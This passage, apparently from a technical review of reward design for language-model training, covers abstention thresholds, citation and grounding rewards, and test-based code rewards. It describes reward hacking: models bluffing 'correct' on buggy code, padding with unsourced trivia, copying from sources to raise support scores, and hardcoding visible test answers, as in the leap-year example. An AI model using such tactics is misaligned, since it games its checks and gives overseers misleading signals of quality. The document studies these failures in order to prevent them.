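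The threshold describes the best choice for a policy that already knows its chance of being right. It doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a policy.

### When training favors a bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov studied rewards that always give credit for one response because a checker can't verify it. They showed models Python functions and asked whether each one was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. It could also answer "correct", which tests can't prove. A working counterexample scored *r*, a failed one scored nothing, and every "correct" answer scored *b*, even if it was a *bluff*, meaning a "correct" answer about a buggy function.

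If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, trying to find one earns p · r on average. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore predicted that honest answers would survive training when

p · r / b > 1

with p measured before reinforcement learning. One of their models, with 3 billion parameters, found a working counterexample in 73.5 percent of its attempts. They set b at 0.3, so r had to exceed about 0.41. Each row below is one run of 100 steps.

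| Payment r | p · r / b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | n/a | 66% | 80% |
| 0.388 | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.510 | 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 0.817 | 2.00 | 74% | 79% |
| 1.225 | 3.00 | 93% | 45% |

Just below the threshold, the model stopped reporting bugs. At 1.25, its rate of bug reports also fell to 0 percent but then began to recover. Half of the programs were correct, and learning to say "correct" about them made the model say it about buggy programs too. This effect faded once its answers about correct programs had settled. At 3.00, learning to report bugs in buggy programs made the model call most correct programs buggy too. A larger reward for honest bug reports therefore helps only up to a point.

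Another test used logic puzzles in which the model could claim, without proving it, that a statement follows from a set of rules. Across seven set-ups covering puzzles, code and arithmetic, no run above the threshold ended in collapse, defined as 20 percent honest answers or fewer.

Some runs just below the threshold avoided collapse because the model's checkable answers improved during training. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between improvement and bluffing. To test this explanation, they replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate. In one puzzle set-up with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker recovered to between 68 and 85 percent honest answers, while all four lottery runs collapsed. The average reward was the same at the start, but only the checker rewarded the model for improving.

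A collapsed model gave false answers but hadn't lost the distinction between true and false. A simple classifier fitted to its activations before training still separated the two kinds of puzzle afterward, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5B model on arithmetic with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a guaranteed 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error. The model is predicted to learn to abstain if λ exceeds p/(1 − p), where p is its accuracy. It solved 70.1 percent of its training problems, so the limit was about 2.3. The model stopped answering problems it could often solve when λ was about 9, but it kept answering when λ was about 3, slightly above the limit, possibly because its accuracy improved before it learned to abstain.

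They suggest starting with a high reward for checkable answers and lowering it once the model's success rate has risen. On the harder puzzles, a model first trained with rewards only for proven answers stayed at least 67 percent honest after the reward was lowered. Models trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4 and 15 percent honest and ended no higher than 47 percent. These experiments used models of at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the conditions near the threshold had only one run.

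Binary RAR gives the same reward for abstaining as for a correct answer, so p · r / b equals p and can't exceed 1. In any group containing both answers and abstentions, the abstentions receive at least as much reward on average. This suggests that training consistently favors abstention wherever the model sometimes makes mistakes. The Qwen3 models didn't abstain on everything, probably because they rarely abstained at the start, the KL penalty limited how far they could change, and training ended after about 2,000 steps. How much they would abstain after longer training is an open question.

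### Rewards based on what the model already knows

One way to discourage needless abstention is to estimate what the model could have said. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, from researchers at Baidu, describes a reward that compares each answer with facts the base model has already produced.

Before training, the researchers have the base model answer each question eight times, then extract the claims and check them against a copy of Wikipedia. They remove duplicates and minor details from the supported claims and use the rest as a checklist for the question. They also use the supported and refuted claims to train a *truthfulness reward model*, which estimates whether a claim is true without seeing any documents. Reinforcement learning then needs no searches, and scoring a response takes about 2 seconds, compared with 11 for VeriScore in the same test.

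The reward has three main parts:

- *Recall* is the share of checklist facts that the response states correctly.
- *Checklist precision* is the share of correct statements among the checklist facts it addresses.
- *Truthfulness* is the average score that the truthfulness model gives to all of its claims.

Suppose the checklist for Elsa Brandt has ten facts, and the policy gets six right, gets one wrong and omits three. Recall is 0.60 and checklist precision is 6/7, or 0.86. If the average truthfulness score is 0.70, weighting recall and precision at ¼ each and truthfulness at ½ gives a total of 0.71. The full reward also has smaller terms for general quality, length and format.

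An answer of "I don't know" scores 0 on all three main parts. This prevents a policy from withholding knowledge that the base model has, but it also gives no credit for abstaining when the base model lacks the knowledge to answer. One variant scores truthfulness only on claims outside the checklist and awards full marks if there are none, so an empty answer would receive the full truthfulness score.

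The table shows results for Qwen2.5 14B, trained directly from the base model. LongWiki's questions are based on Wikipedia, and its recall is measured at K = 32. The win rate compares answers on LongFact with the base model's.

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | n/a |
| FActScore | 54.8% | 47.3% | 53.2% | 54.7% |
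| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

The truthfulness score alone produced the most precise answers but cut recall almost in half. The checklist alone kept recall high without improving precision on LongWiki. Together, they improved precision with no loss of recall, which supports penalizing the policy for leaving out facts it could state correctly.

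Part of the improvement probably comes from the weak starting point, a base model without ordinary instruction training. When the researchers started from the instruction-tuned version, FActScore rose from 61.1 to 65.0 percent and LongWiki precision from 54.8 to 58.0 percent. LongWiki recall still rose by 16 points. The method also inherits gaps in the base model's knowledge, because a true fact that never appears in the eight sampled answers can't enter the checklist.

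Luo and colleagues use claim checks to train a model to choose which parts of its reasoning to use in its answer. In their method, Calibration-Aware Generation, the model marks each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable, then builds its answer mainly from the reliable steps. In a long answer, the model can therefore abstain on one claim and still answer the rest of the question.

Luo and colleagues train the model with supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning with a factuality reward. The model first reasons and answers as usual. VeriScore then checks the claims in each reasoning step, and a step is labeled reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold. GPT-5 rewrites the answer to remove or soften anything that came from an unreliable step. In a check of 1,000 answers, this rewriting raised average precision from 67.8 to 79.8 percent. Fine-tuning then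 teaches the model to produce both the labels and the rewritten answers.

They justify the threshold with the same trade-off as in the scoring rules, applied to each step. If including a correct step gains u₁ and including a wrong one loses u₂, the model should include a step only when its probability of being correct exceeds u₂/(u₁ + u₂).

Smaller models then receive a second stage of training. Each one writes a response and learns to match the probabilities that a larger model, trained in the same way, assigns to each token. The scores below are F1@K averaged over five benchmarks.

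| Model | Untrained | Binary RAR | Supervised stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60.6 | 59.7 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 65.8 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.5 | 68.5 | 73.1 | n/a |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.1 | 71.8 | n/a |

A Qwen3 8B baseline trained to refuse whole questions scored only 30.2, because a refusal leaves out every true claim along with the false ones.

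The labels appear to affect what the model writes. Answers became longer when Luo and colleagues changed unreliable labels to reliable ones, and shorter when they did the reverse. Removing the labels from training also lowered Qwen3 14B's score on biographies from 54.7 to 48.1.

The method shortened the Qwen3 models' answers by 56 to 63 percent. Luo and colleagues say this did not reduce informativeness, but they measure informativeness by recall at K, so an answer cut from 2K true claims to K still gets a perfect score.

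## Rewarding citations that can be checked

A claim checker has to search for its own evidence, and it often finds too little to decide. When a response cites its sources, the verifier can open those instead. A citation reward can test three things:

- *Existence*: whether the cited source is real.
- *Support*: whether the source backs the claim attached to it.
- *Need*: whether a claim without a citation should have one.

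A model might claim that Elsa Brandt won the Keller Prize in 1994. If it cites a biography that doesn't exist, the citation fails the existence test. If it cites the prize's website, which doesn't list the winners, the source exists but doesn't support the claim. If it cites nothing, the claim fails the need test because, unlike "chemists study matter", it needs a source.

A program can check whether a cited source exists by looking it up in a database. Deciding whether the source supports the claim and whether a citation is needed takes judgment, so developers usually use a language model for both. If a reward checks only cited claims, a policy can avoid checks on its doubtful claims by leaving them uncited.

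Training on quoted evidence goes back to two systems that predate ChatGPT. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web through a text browser and saved passages. People who could see those passages chose between its answers, and a reward model was trained on their choices. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) had to back each answer with a quotation, and its software allowed only text that appeared word for word on a retrieved page, so it couldn't invent quotations. Raters found its answers plausible and supported 80 percent of the time on a set of search questions and 67 percent of the time on open-ended ones. The GopherCite paper also points out that a supported answer can be false. This can happen when the quoted page repeats a myth.

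### How DR Tulu computes its citation reward

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model to write long research reports with citations, using a citation reward that includes all three tests. The model searches the web and scientific papers, and every snippet it retrieves has an ID. In the report, it wraps each sourced claim in a tag that lists the IDs of the claim's source snippets. The citation reward is added to a larger training signal from *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria that a language model writes for each question and revises during training.

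To compute it, a language model first extracts the claims from the report. A program looks up each cited ID in the store of retrieved snippets. For each claim with a citation, a judge reads all of its snippets together and gives two scores:

- Support, s, is 1 if the snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it, and 0 if they don't.
- Relevance, v, is 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't.

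For a claim without a citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. If it does, s is 0, and otherwise s is 1. In both cases v is 1. The score for each claim is the F1 of the two numbers, 2sv/(s + v), or 0 if both are 0. The reward for the whole report is

R = 0.6 · (mean F1 of all claims) + 0.4 · (share of cited IDs that resolve)

An ID resolves if it belongs to a snippet in the store. A report with no citations gets 0 for the second term.

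Suppose the policy has retrieved three snippets about Elsa Brandt. Snippet a1 gives her birth as "Basel in 1953", a2 is an old ETH Zurich course list with her name, and a3 describes the Keller Prize without naming its winners. The policy makes three claims:

| Claim | Cited ID | Support | Relevance | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She taught at ETH Zurich. | a2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She was born in Basel in 1951. | a1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
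| She won the Keller Prize in 1994. | b9 (invented) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean F1 is 0.56, and two of the three IDs resolve. The reward is therefore 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.67, or 0.60. The policy could raise it by changing how it handles the prize:

| Treatment of the third claim | Mean F1 | IDs that resolve | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the invented ID b9 | 0.56 | 2 of 3 | 0.60 |
| Cites a3, which doesn't name the winners | 0.56 | 3 of 3 | 0.73 |
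| Keeps the claim without a citation | 0.56 | 2 of 2 | 0.73 |
| Deletes the claim | 0.83 | 2 of 2 | 0.90 |
| Replaces it with "Chemists study matter" | 0.89 | 2 of 2 | 0.93 |

The reward is rightly much higher for deleting an unsupported claim than for giving it a bad citation. But it is higher still for adding a statement that needs no source, so, like factual precision, it encourages padding.

The second term also gives a policy that can't find support a higher reward for citing an irrelevant snippet than for citing nothing. If all three claims cited real snippets that supported none of them, the mean F1 would be 0 but the reward would still be 0.4. The same claims with no citations would receive 0. GRPO limits this effect because once every response in a group cites only real IDs, they all receive the same 0.4, and only differences in F1 affect the update.

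Another weakness is that the judge reads a claim's snippets as one block. If one snippet supports the claim and nine are useless, the block is still relevant and still supports the claim, so the formula doesn't penalize the useless ones.

### What happened to DR Tulu's citations

Shao and colleagues measured citation quality on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature. *Citation precision* is roughly the share of citations that support their claims, and *citation recall* is roughly the share of claims that have adequate support. Between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, precision rose by 25.2 points and recall by 20.0. The score for covering the expected content rose by 11.0 points, and the score for how much of the answer is relevant rose by 7.8. The overall score rose by 16.0 points, the average of these four gains, so better citations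 seem to account for about 70 percent of the improvement on this benchmark. The judge used in the test came from a different company than the one used in training, which makes it less likely that the policy had only learned to write answers that one judge scores highly.

It's much less clear that the citation reward produced these gains. It was active for only 1,300 of the 4,000 training steps. Shao and colleagues turned it off after step 650 because it had stopped improving performance and its many calls to the judge slowed training. They turned it back on at step 3,350, after citation quality had dropped. They also split one training run into branches with and without the citation reward, and the two performed comparably. They conclude that the rubrics produced the model's overall gains. The drop in citation quality suggests that the citation reward may still be needed to keep citations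 accurate over a long run.

One example report shows how an ID lookup can miss an unsupported claim. The report answers a question about a mutation linked to a form of migraine. It cites one snippet for the claim that catalogs list the mutation as harmful, and later cites the same snippet for the claim that catalogs emphasize the need for laboratory tests of such mutations. The ID resolves both times, but a catalog entry is unlikely to support both claims.

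Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained another 8B research model with a similar mix of rewards:

R = 0.5 · rubric + 0.2 · format + 0.2 · citations + 0.1 · search

The citation term again scores each claim against its cited sources. At this weight, perfect citations earn at most 0.2 more than worthless ones, so a report can make up for bad citations by covering more of the rubric. However, the rubric supplies part of the grounding. Zhu and colleagues derive the question and its criteria from retrieved documents, so each factual criterion has supporting documents. This helps a judge recognize correct content, but a report can still state a fact correctly and cite the wrong source for it.

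### Citing only retrieved records

A 2026 audit of ACL conferences, a leading series on language technology, found about 300 papers that cited nonexistent work. Developers can prevent invented references without a reward by letting the model cite only records that a search has returned.

*ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used this restriction to train Qwen3 4B to find sources. The model receives a passage from a computer science paper with one citation removed. It can take up to five actions to search Semantic Scholar, inspect papers and select one. The reward is 1 if it selects the paper originally cited and 0 otherwise. The training set contained only 350 passages, all from 2024 papers. The 299 test passages came from 2025 papers, and none of the works they cited appeared in the 2024 data.

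The table separates failures where the search never returns the cited paper from those where it does but the model doesn't choose it. The first row shows results for a simple program that searches for the first eight content words of the passage and takes the top result.

| System | Search returned the cited paper | Model chose it once returned | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 35.5% | n/a | 35.5% |
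| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 58.6% | 84.2% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained | 68.1% | 87.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70.9% | 89.8% | 63.7% |

Training added 10.4 points, mostly through better searches. Accuracy on biomedical papers also rose, from 42.9 to 54.1 percent, without any biomedical training data. The trained 4B model beat the larger gpt-oss-20b (49.7 percent) but not Gemma 4 31B (72.0 percent), neither of which had this training. Choi and colleagues did not compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on successful searches, which might have worked as well.

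The trained model still failed on about 40 percent of passages. In 32 percent, its searches never returned the cited paper, and in 8 percent they returned it but the model didn't choose it. Real searches are probably harder than this test, because Choi and colleagues kept only passages whose own words, when searched on Semantic Scholar, returned the cited paper in the top 20 results.

Every paper the model selects exists, so its mistakes are real papers cited in the wrong place. The reward makes these mistakes likely because a wrong paper and no paper both earn 0, so guessing can't lower the model's score. The same is true of a rule that scores only accuracy. A writing assistant trained this way would tend to cite a poorly chosen paper rather than none.

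The reward also doesn't measure whether the cited paper supports the claim. Choi and colleagues treat the author's choice of citation as a sign of the right source and leave checking the claim against the paper to a later stage. A model might therefore get no reward for citing a different paper that supports the passage equally well, and it would get a reward of 1 for reproducing an author's mistaken citation.

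### Citation stuffing

A policy can also make its text look well sourced by citing far more than the text needs, which is called *citation stuffing*. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) penalizes this in a reward for models that write peer reviews of scientific papers and authors' replies to those reviews. The models search a local index of about 593,000 computer science preprints. The citation reward has two parts, and a program computes both without an AI judge.

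The first part checks consistency. A review gets 1 if its in-text citations match its reference list exactly and −1 if they don't. It loses 0.6 for duplicate references and 0.3 for references numbered out of order. It also loses reward if it has more than 3.5 in-text citations per listed source, so a review with three references can have ten in-text citations without penalty, but not eleven. A separate limit on the number of references, typically two to five, keeps a policy from getting around the ratio by listing more sources.

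The second part compares each reference with the logs of the model's searches. If any reference's title and identifier don't match a paper that a search returned, the whole review scores −1. Su and colleagues chose this strict rule because a single fabricated reference can destroy a review's credibility.

They trained a 30B Qwen3 model on this reward, along with terms for format, number of searches and similarity to human reviews. They then scored it and three commercial models with the same search tool. The last column assumes that a review with a clean reference list gets a grounding score of 1, which would fit the reported averages.

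| Reviewer | Consistency | Grounding | Reviews with every reference in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.69 | −0.78 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −0.37 | −0.66 | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.45 | −0.46 | 27% |
| Qwen3 30B, before training | −0.93 | −0.82 | 9% |
| InternReviewer | 0.79 | 0.86 | 93% |

The test fails a real paper that a model remembers but didn't look up, just as it fails an invented one, and it might also fail a paper that the manuscript itself discusses. These numbers therefore do not show that commercial models invent references in most of their reviews. Claude and Gemini also scored poorly on the required format, which may have lowered their other scores, while InternReviewer had been trained on the rules that the test applied.

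The table does show that the policy learned to follow the rules. The consistency score rose from −0.93 to 0.82 within 100 steps and then leveled off, while the grounding score kept improving for most of the 800 steps.

Annotators noticed little of this change. They preferred the untrained model's reviews to human ones in 80 percent of comparisons and the trained model's in 85 percent. GPT-5.2 reached 90 percent despite its negative citation scores. All the reported rates are multiples of 5 percent, so there may have been as few as 20 comparisons per model. In that case, the trained model won only one more comparison than the untrained one.

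Neither part of the reward tests whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. A policy could run one search, list the top three results and mention each once. Su and colleagues report that fabricated citations and claims attributed to the wrong paper still occur occasionally.

### How copying raises a support score

A policy can pass a test of whether sources support its claims by copying from those sources. Shao and colleagues note that copying can raise citation precision, and their rubrics can gain a criterion against it when it appears during training.

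*Copying Is Not Grounding* measures this exploit in models that answer a question from passages in the prompt. A checker estimates the probability that the passages support each sentence of the answer, and a sentence passes at 0.5 or above. The *faithfulness reward* is the share of sentences that pass. The researchers call a sentence *copied* if at least half of its words fall within runs of five or more words taken from the passages, and *authored* otherwise.

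Before any training, the checker rejected the authored sentences of Qwen3.5 9B 3.7 times as often as its copied ones on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that call for long answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio was 3.2. People found a similar gap in another dataset, where 12.2 percent of authored sentences and 1.9 percent of copied ones lacked support. If ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and authored sentences that pass, the reward is

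R = s_a + ρ (s_c − s_a)

People found rates of 0.878 for s_a and 0.981 for s_c. At these rates, a policy that increases its copied share from 40 to 90 percent would raise R from about 0.92 to 0.97 without making any authored sentence more reliable.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5 9B on the faithfulness reward in several ways. The table shows the results on ASQA. Copying is the share of words in copied runs. A *vacuous* sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column is the share of expected short answers that appear in the response.

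| Training | Reward | Copying | Words | Vacuous | Refusals | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |
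| DPO, pairs with equal copying | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but the answers shrank to short copied extracts that often didn't answer the user's question. The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the policy instead wrote less, refused more and produced more vacuous sentences. With a penalty on copying, the policy declined almost two thirds of the questions. DPO increased copying even when the two answers in each training pair had copied about equally.

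GRPO adds to the problem because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so it barely distinguishes sentences that the model wrote and supported from ones that it copied. In samples from the untrained models, it would have reinforced 75.5 percent of the sentences that the model wrote itself with real support, 72.0 percent of the copied sentences and 58.8 percent of the vacuous ones. These percentages exclude sentences whose probability it would not have changed.

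### Giving credit only for authored sentences

The proposed remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes both the reward and the advantage. A sentence gets a credit of 0 if it is copied, vacuous or unsupported. To test for vacuity, the same checker compares the sentence with the question instead of the passages. This excludes many of the trivial claims that inflate factual precision. Any other sentence gets

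credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5

where p is the checker's probability that the passages support it. The credit is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.26 at 0.6, 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 at certainty, so the policy gains by writing sentences that the checker is surer of.

ASC then computes advantages from credits the way GRPO computes them from rewards, but it compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group instead of comparing whole answers. Suppose a user asks, "What did the chemist Elsa Brandt do at ETH Zurich?", and the policy writes two answers of three sentences each. All three sentences in answer A pass the ordinary support test, but only one in answer B does.

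| Sentence | GRPO advantage | ASC credit | ASC advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: copied from a passage | +1.0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| A: "Elsa Brandt was a chemist." | +1.0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| A: authored, p = 0.90 | +1.0 | 0.85 | +1.3 |
| B: authored, p = 0.98 | −1.0 | 0.97 | +1.6 |
| B: authored, unsupported | −1.0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| B: authored, unsupported | −1.0 | 0 | −0.7 |

GRPO reinforces the copied and vacuous sentences, and it discourages the best-supported authored sentence because that sentence appears in the weaker answer. ASC does the reverse. A sentence with a credit of 0 can't get a positive advantage, because 0 is the lowest credit and so can't exceed the group's mean.

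The researchers trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five question sets, for 20 combinations. They compared ASC against GRPO with a KL penalty, against the copy penalty, and against a "sentence reward" that scores each sentence for support but ignores copying and vacuity. All runs used the same KL penalty. A judge not used in training decided whether authored sentences were supported, and a second held-out checker counted the supported ones. The figures below are averages over the five question sets.

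| Model and training | Authored sentences without support | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copying | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, untrained | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 17.9% | 1.1 | 38.0% | 4.7% |
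| GRPO with KL penalty | 12.5% | 1.1 | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Copy penalty | 12.2% | 1.4 | 15.5% | 7.0% |
| Sentence reward | 10.7% | 1.0 | 42.6% | 4.0% |
| ASC | 10.9% | 1.6 | 24.8% | 0.7% |

ASC stood out because its models made fewer errors while writing more, though it did not always have the lowest error rate. At the median of the 20 combinations, its error rate on authored sentences fell by 38 percent, and the number of supported authored sentences rose by 46 percent. The other three methods also reduced errors by about a third, but in 55 of their 60 results the policy copied more, refused more, wrote more vacuous sentences or gave much shorter answers than before.

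Human annotators confirmed the improvement for Llama 3.1 8B on one set, where the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2 to 24.8 percent. In blind comparisons of 75 pairs of answers, they preferred ASC's answer 22 times and the untrained model's 12 times, and had no preference in the rest. Two AI judges rated ASC's answers about equal to the untrained model's overall, with win rates of 51.0 and 49.1 percent. Neither judge rated any of the other methods above the untrained model, though all of them had raised the faithfulness reward.

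The researchers also tested ASC on Qwen3.5 9B with parts of the method removed. Without the copy test, copying rose from 22.2 to 33.3 percent, above the untrained model's rate. Without the vacuity test, the share of unsupported authored sentences rose from 3.7 to 7.5 percent on questions written by experts. When they kept ASC's credits but gave each sentence the advantage of its whole answer, the policy wrote more supported sentences but made more errors on four of the five sets.

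The copy test detects only matching words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. In these runs, the policy did not learn to exploit this, though it might in a longer run. ASC's answers contained fewer near-copies than the untrained model's in 17 of the 20 combinations, and fewer of their authored sentences fell just below the copying threshold (9.2 percent against 11.3). Each of the other methods had only one run per model, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

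ASC also gives no credit for copying, which suits a user who wants a synthesis. A lawyer looking for the exact wording of a contract would prefer a quotation, and an ordinary faithfulness reward already encourages quoting. GopherCite placed the quotation next to a separate answer so a reader could compare them.

ASC compares a sentence with all the passages together and doesn't check citations. A sentence supported by one passage would earn full credit even if it cited the wrong one, so a developer would still need a term like DR Tulu's to catch citations that don't support their sentences. The two rewards also score statements that need no source differently. DR Tulu gives them full credit, which encourages padding, whereas ASC gives no credit to those that the question alone supports.

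ASC gives no credit for declining to answer, and models trained with it refused less often than untrained ones, even on questions that the passages don't answer. On those questions, the AI judge preferred the untrained model's refusal. The researchers suggest adding a separate reward for justified refusals.

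## Rewarding code by running it

Training software can check a program by running it on inputs with known answers and comparing the outputs. This can be more mechanical than checking a citation, which requires judging what a passage means. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and recommends rewarding code this way wherever usable tests exist, whether the policy is writing new code, translating code into another language or fixing bugs.

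The reward depends heavily on the tests, which may pass wrong programs or fail correct ones. A policy may also learn to satisfy the tests without doing the task.

### From a program to a score

The training software typically computes the reward in five steps:

1. It extracts the program from the response.
2. It copies the program into a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files and network connections the program can reach.
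3. It runs each test, which gives the program an input and compares the output with the expected one.
4. It stops any test that exceeds a time limit and counts it as failed, because some programs never finish.
5. It combines the results into a reward.

If tᵢ is 1 when test i passes and 0 when it fails, an all-or-nothing reward for n tests is

R = t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ

and a reward with partial credit is

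R = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / n

On hard tasks, few programs earn an all-or-nothing reward, so in many GRPO groups every sample scores zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Partial credit distinguishes programs that nearly work from those that fail completely, but it also rewards programs that don't work.

Masud and colleagues describe several compromises. CodeRL, from 2022, uses graded penalties and a second network that learns to estimate a program's value. PPO-Coder adds a reward for structural similarity to a reference solution. Posterior-GRPO rewards good reasoning only when the program passes its tests, so reasoning can't make up for a failed test as style can under Peng and colleagues' reward.

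For changes to an existing software project, developers usually run two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the policy has fixed the problem. The other passes on the original code and should still pass afterward, which shows that the fix hasn't broken anything else. Running a whole project's tests thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so a system called SWE-RL instead rewards similarity to the human-written fix. This reward doesn't test whether the policy's fix works.

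### Three programs and five tests

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns True for leap years and False otherwise. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. The prompt shows five tests, in which 1996, 2000 and 2024 should return True and 1900 and 2019 should return False. The developers also keep five hidden tests for 1600, 1800, 2016, 2022 and 2028.

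| Program | Visible tests passed | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the full rule | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 5 of 5 |
| Checks only whether 4 divides the year | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 4 of 5 |
| Lists the five expected answers, otherwise returns False | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 of 5 |

On the visible tests, both rewards give the full rule and the list of answers the same score. In a GRPO group where every other program checks only for divisibility by 4, the all-or-nothing reward would reinforce the list. The divisibility check loses its reward only because someone thought to include 1900, the only test it fails.

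Hidden tests expose the list, but a policy that trains on the same task many times can learn a fixed set of tests from the reward. Choosing new years at random for each response prevents this, although the developers then need a trusted solution to compute the expected answers.

Randomized tests are much better at catching memorized answers than rare mistakes. Of every 400 years, 97 are leap years, and the list of memorized answers returns False for nearly all of them, so testing ten random years exposes it about 94 percent of the time. The divisibility check is wrong for only 3 years in 400, so even 100 random years expose it only 53 percent of the time. Catching it reliably requires a test chosen to target that mistake.

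A judge that reads the code without running it would probably spot the list at once. But it has to predict what the program does, so it may accept a plausible mistake or a misleading comment and miss errors that running the code would catch.

### Weak tests and wrong programs

Widely used test sets often miss cases, as the leap-year tests without 1900 do. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that answer-matching rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers, whereas tests for code err mostly by accepting wrong programs. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems. When researchers expanded its tests 80-fold, measured success fell by up to 19 to 29 percent.

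Rajan's audit used an automated attacker to search for incorrect fixes that would still pass the tests. The attacker found one for 28.5 percent of the sampled problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI built from real problems in open-source Python projects. It also succeeded on at least 25 percent of tasks in R2E-Gym, a training environment.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran a preregistered experiment to measure how the choice of tests affects what a policy learns. Two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B trained on the same 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP dataset. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from MBPP+, which has about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Both used GRPO for 400 steps with no KL penalty. Zhang ran each version with five random seeds and repeated the experiment on two other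 models of similar size.

The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. But on 292 tasks outside the training set, the model trained on them did only 0.20 points worse, with a 90 percent interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. That was well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. This may be partly because the models improved little under either reward. Their scores on new MBPP tasks rose by only 2.3 to 2.9 points, which left little improvement for weak tests to reduce.

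About 15 percent of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, before and throughout training. Zhang audited all 2,821 of these false positives from the Qwen runs and confirmed that 48 percent contained real mistakes. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests or their set-up, such as invalid inputs, time limits and expected outputs that excluded correct programs. The confirmed share was 45 percent for one of the other models and 63 percent for the third, whose programs were audited less thoroughly.

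In about 12 percent of the Qwen groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so GRPO reinforced only programs that the extra tests rejected. Even so, false positives did not become more common. The same was true when Zhang trained the other two models for 800 steps, although a small rise in one of them could easily have gone undetected.

The untrained models already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs. On the largest persistent source of false positives, the 55 programs with confirmed mistakes were all different, so the policy had not converged on a single exploit. Training seems to have rewarded ordinary mistakes without teaching the policy to seek them out. Because the models were small and the programs short, the result is little evidence about whether a stronger model would learn to exploit the same gaps.

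Developers can find many of these gaps before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how often those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. That failure rate predicted which tasks would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the false positives, though some of the tests that need repair are the extra ones.

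Automated repairs need checking too. In Rajan's audit, 61.9 percent of the replacement tests that a language model wrote rejected the known correct fix. A procedure that ran candidate repairs in a sandbox fixed 9 of 11 faulty tasks for $3.60.

#### How well judges can read the same mistakes

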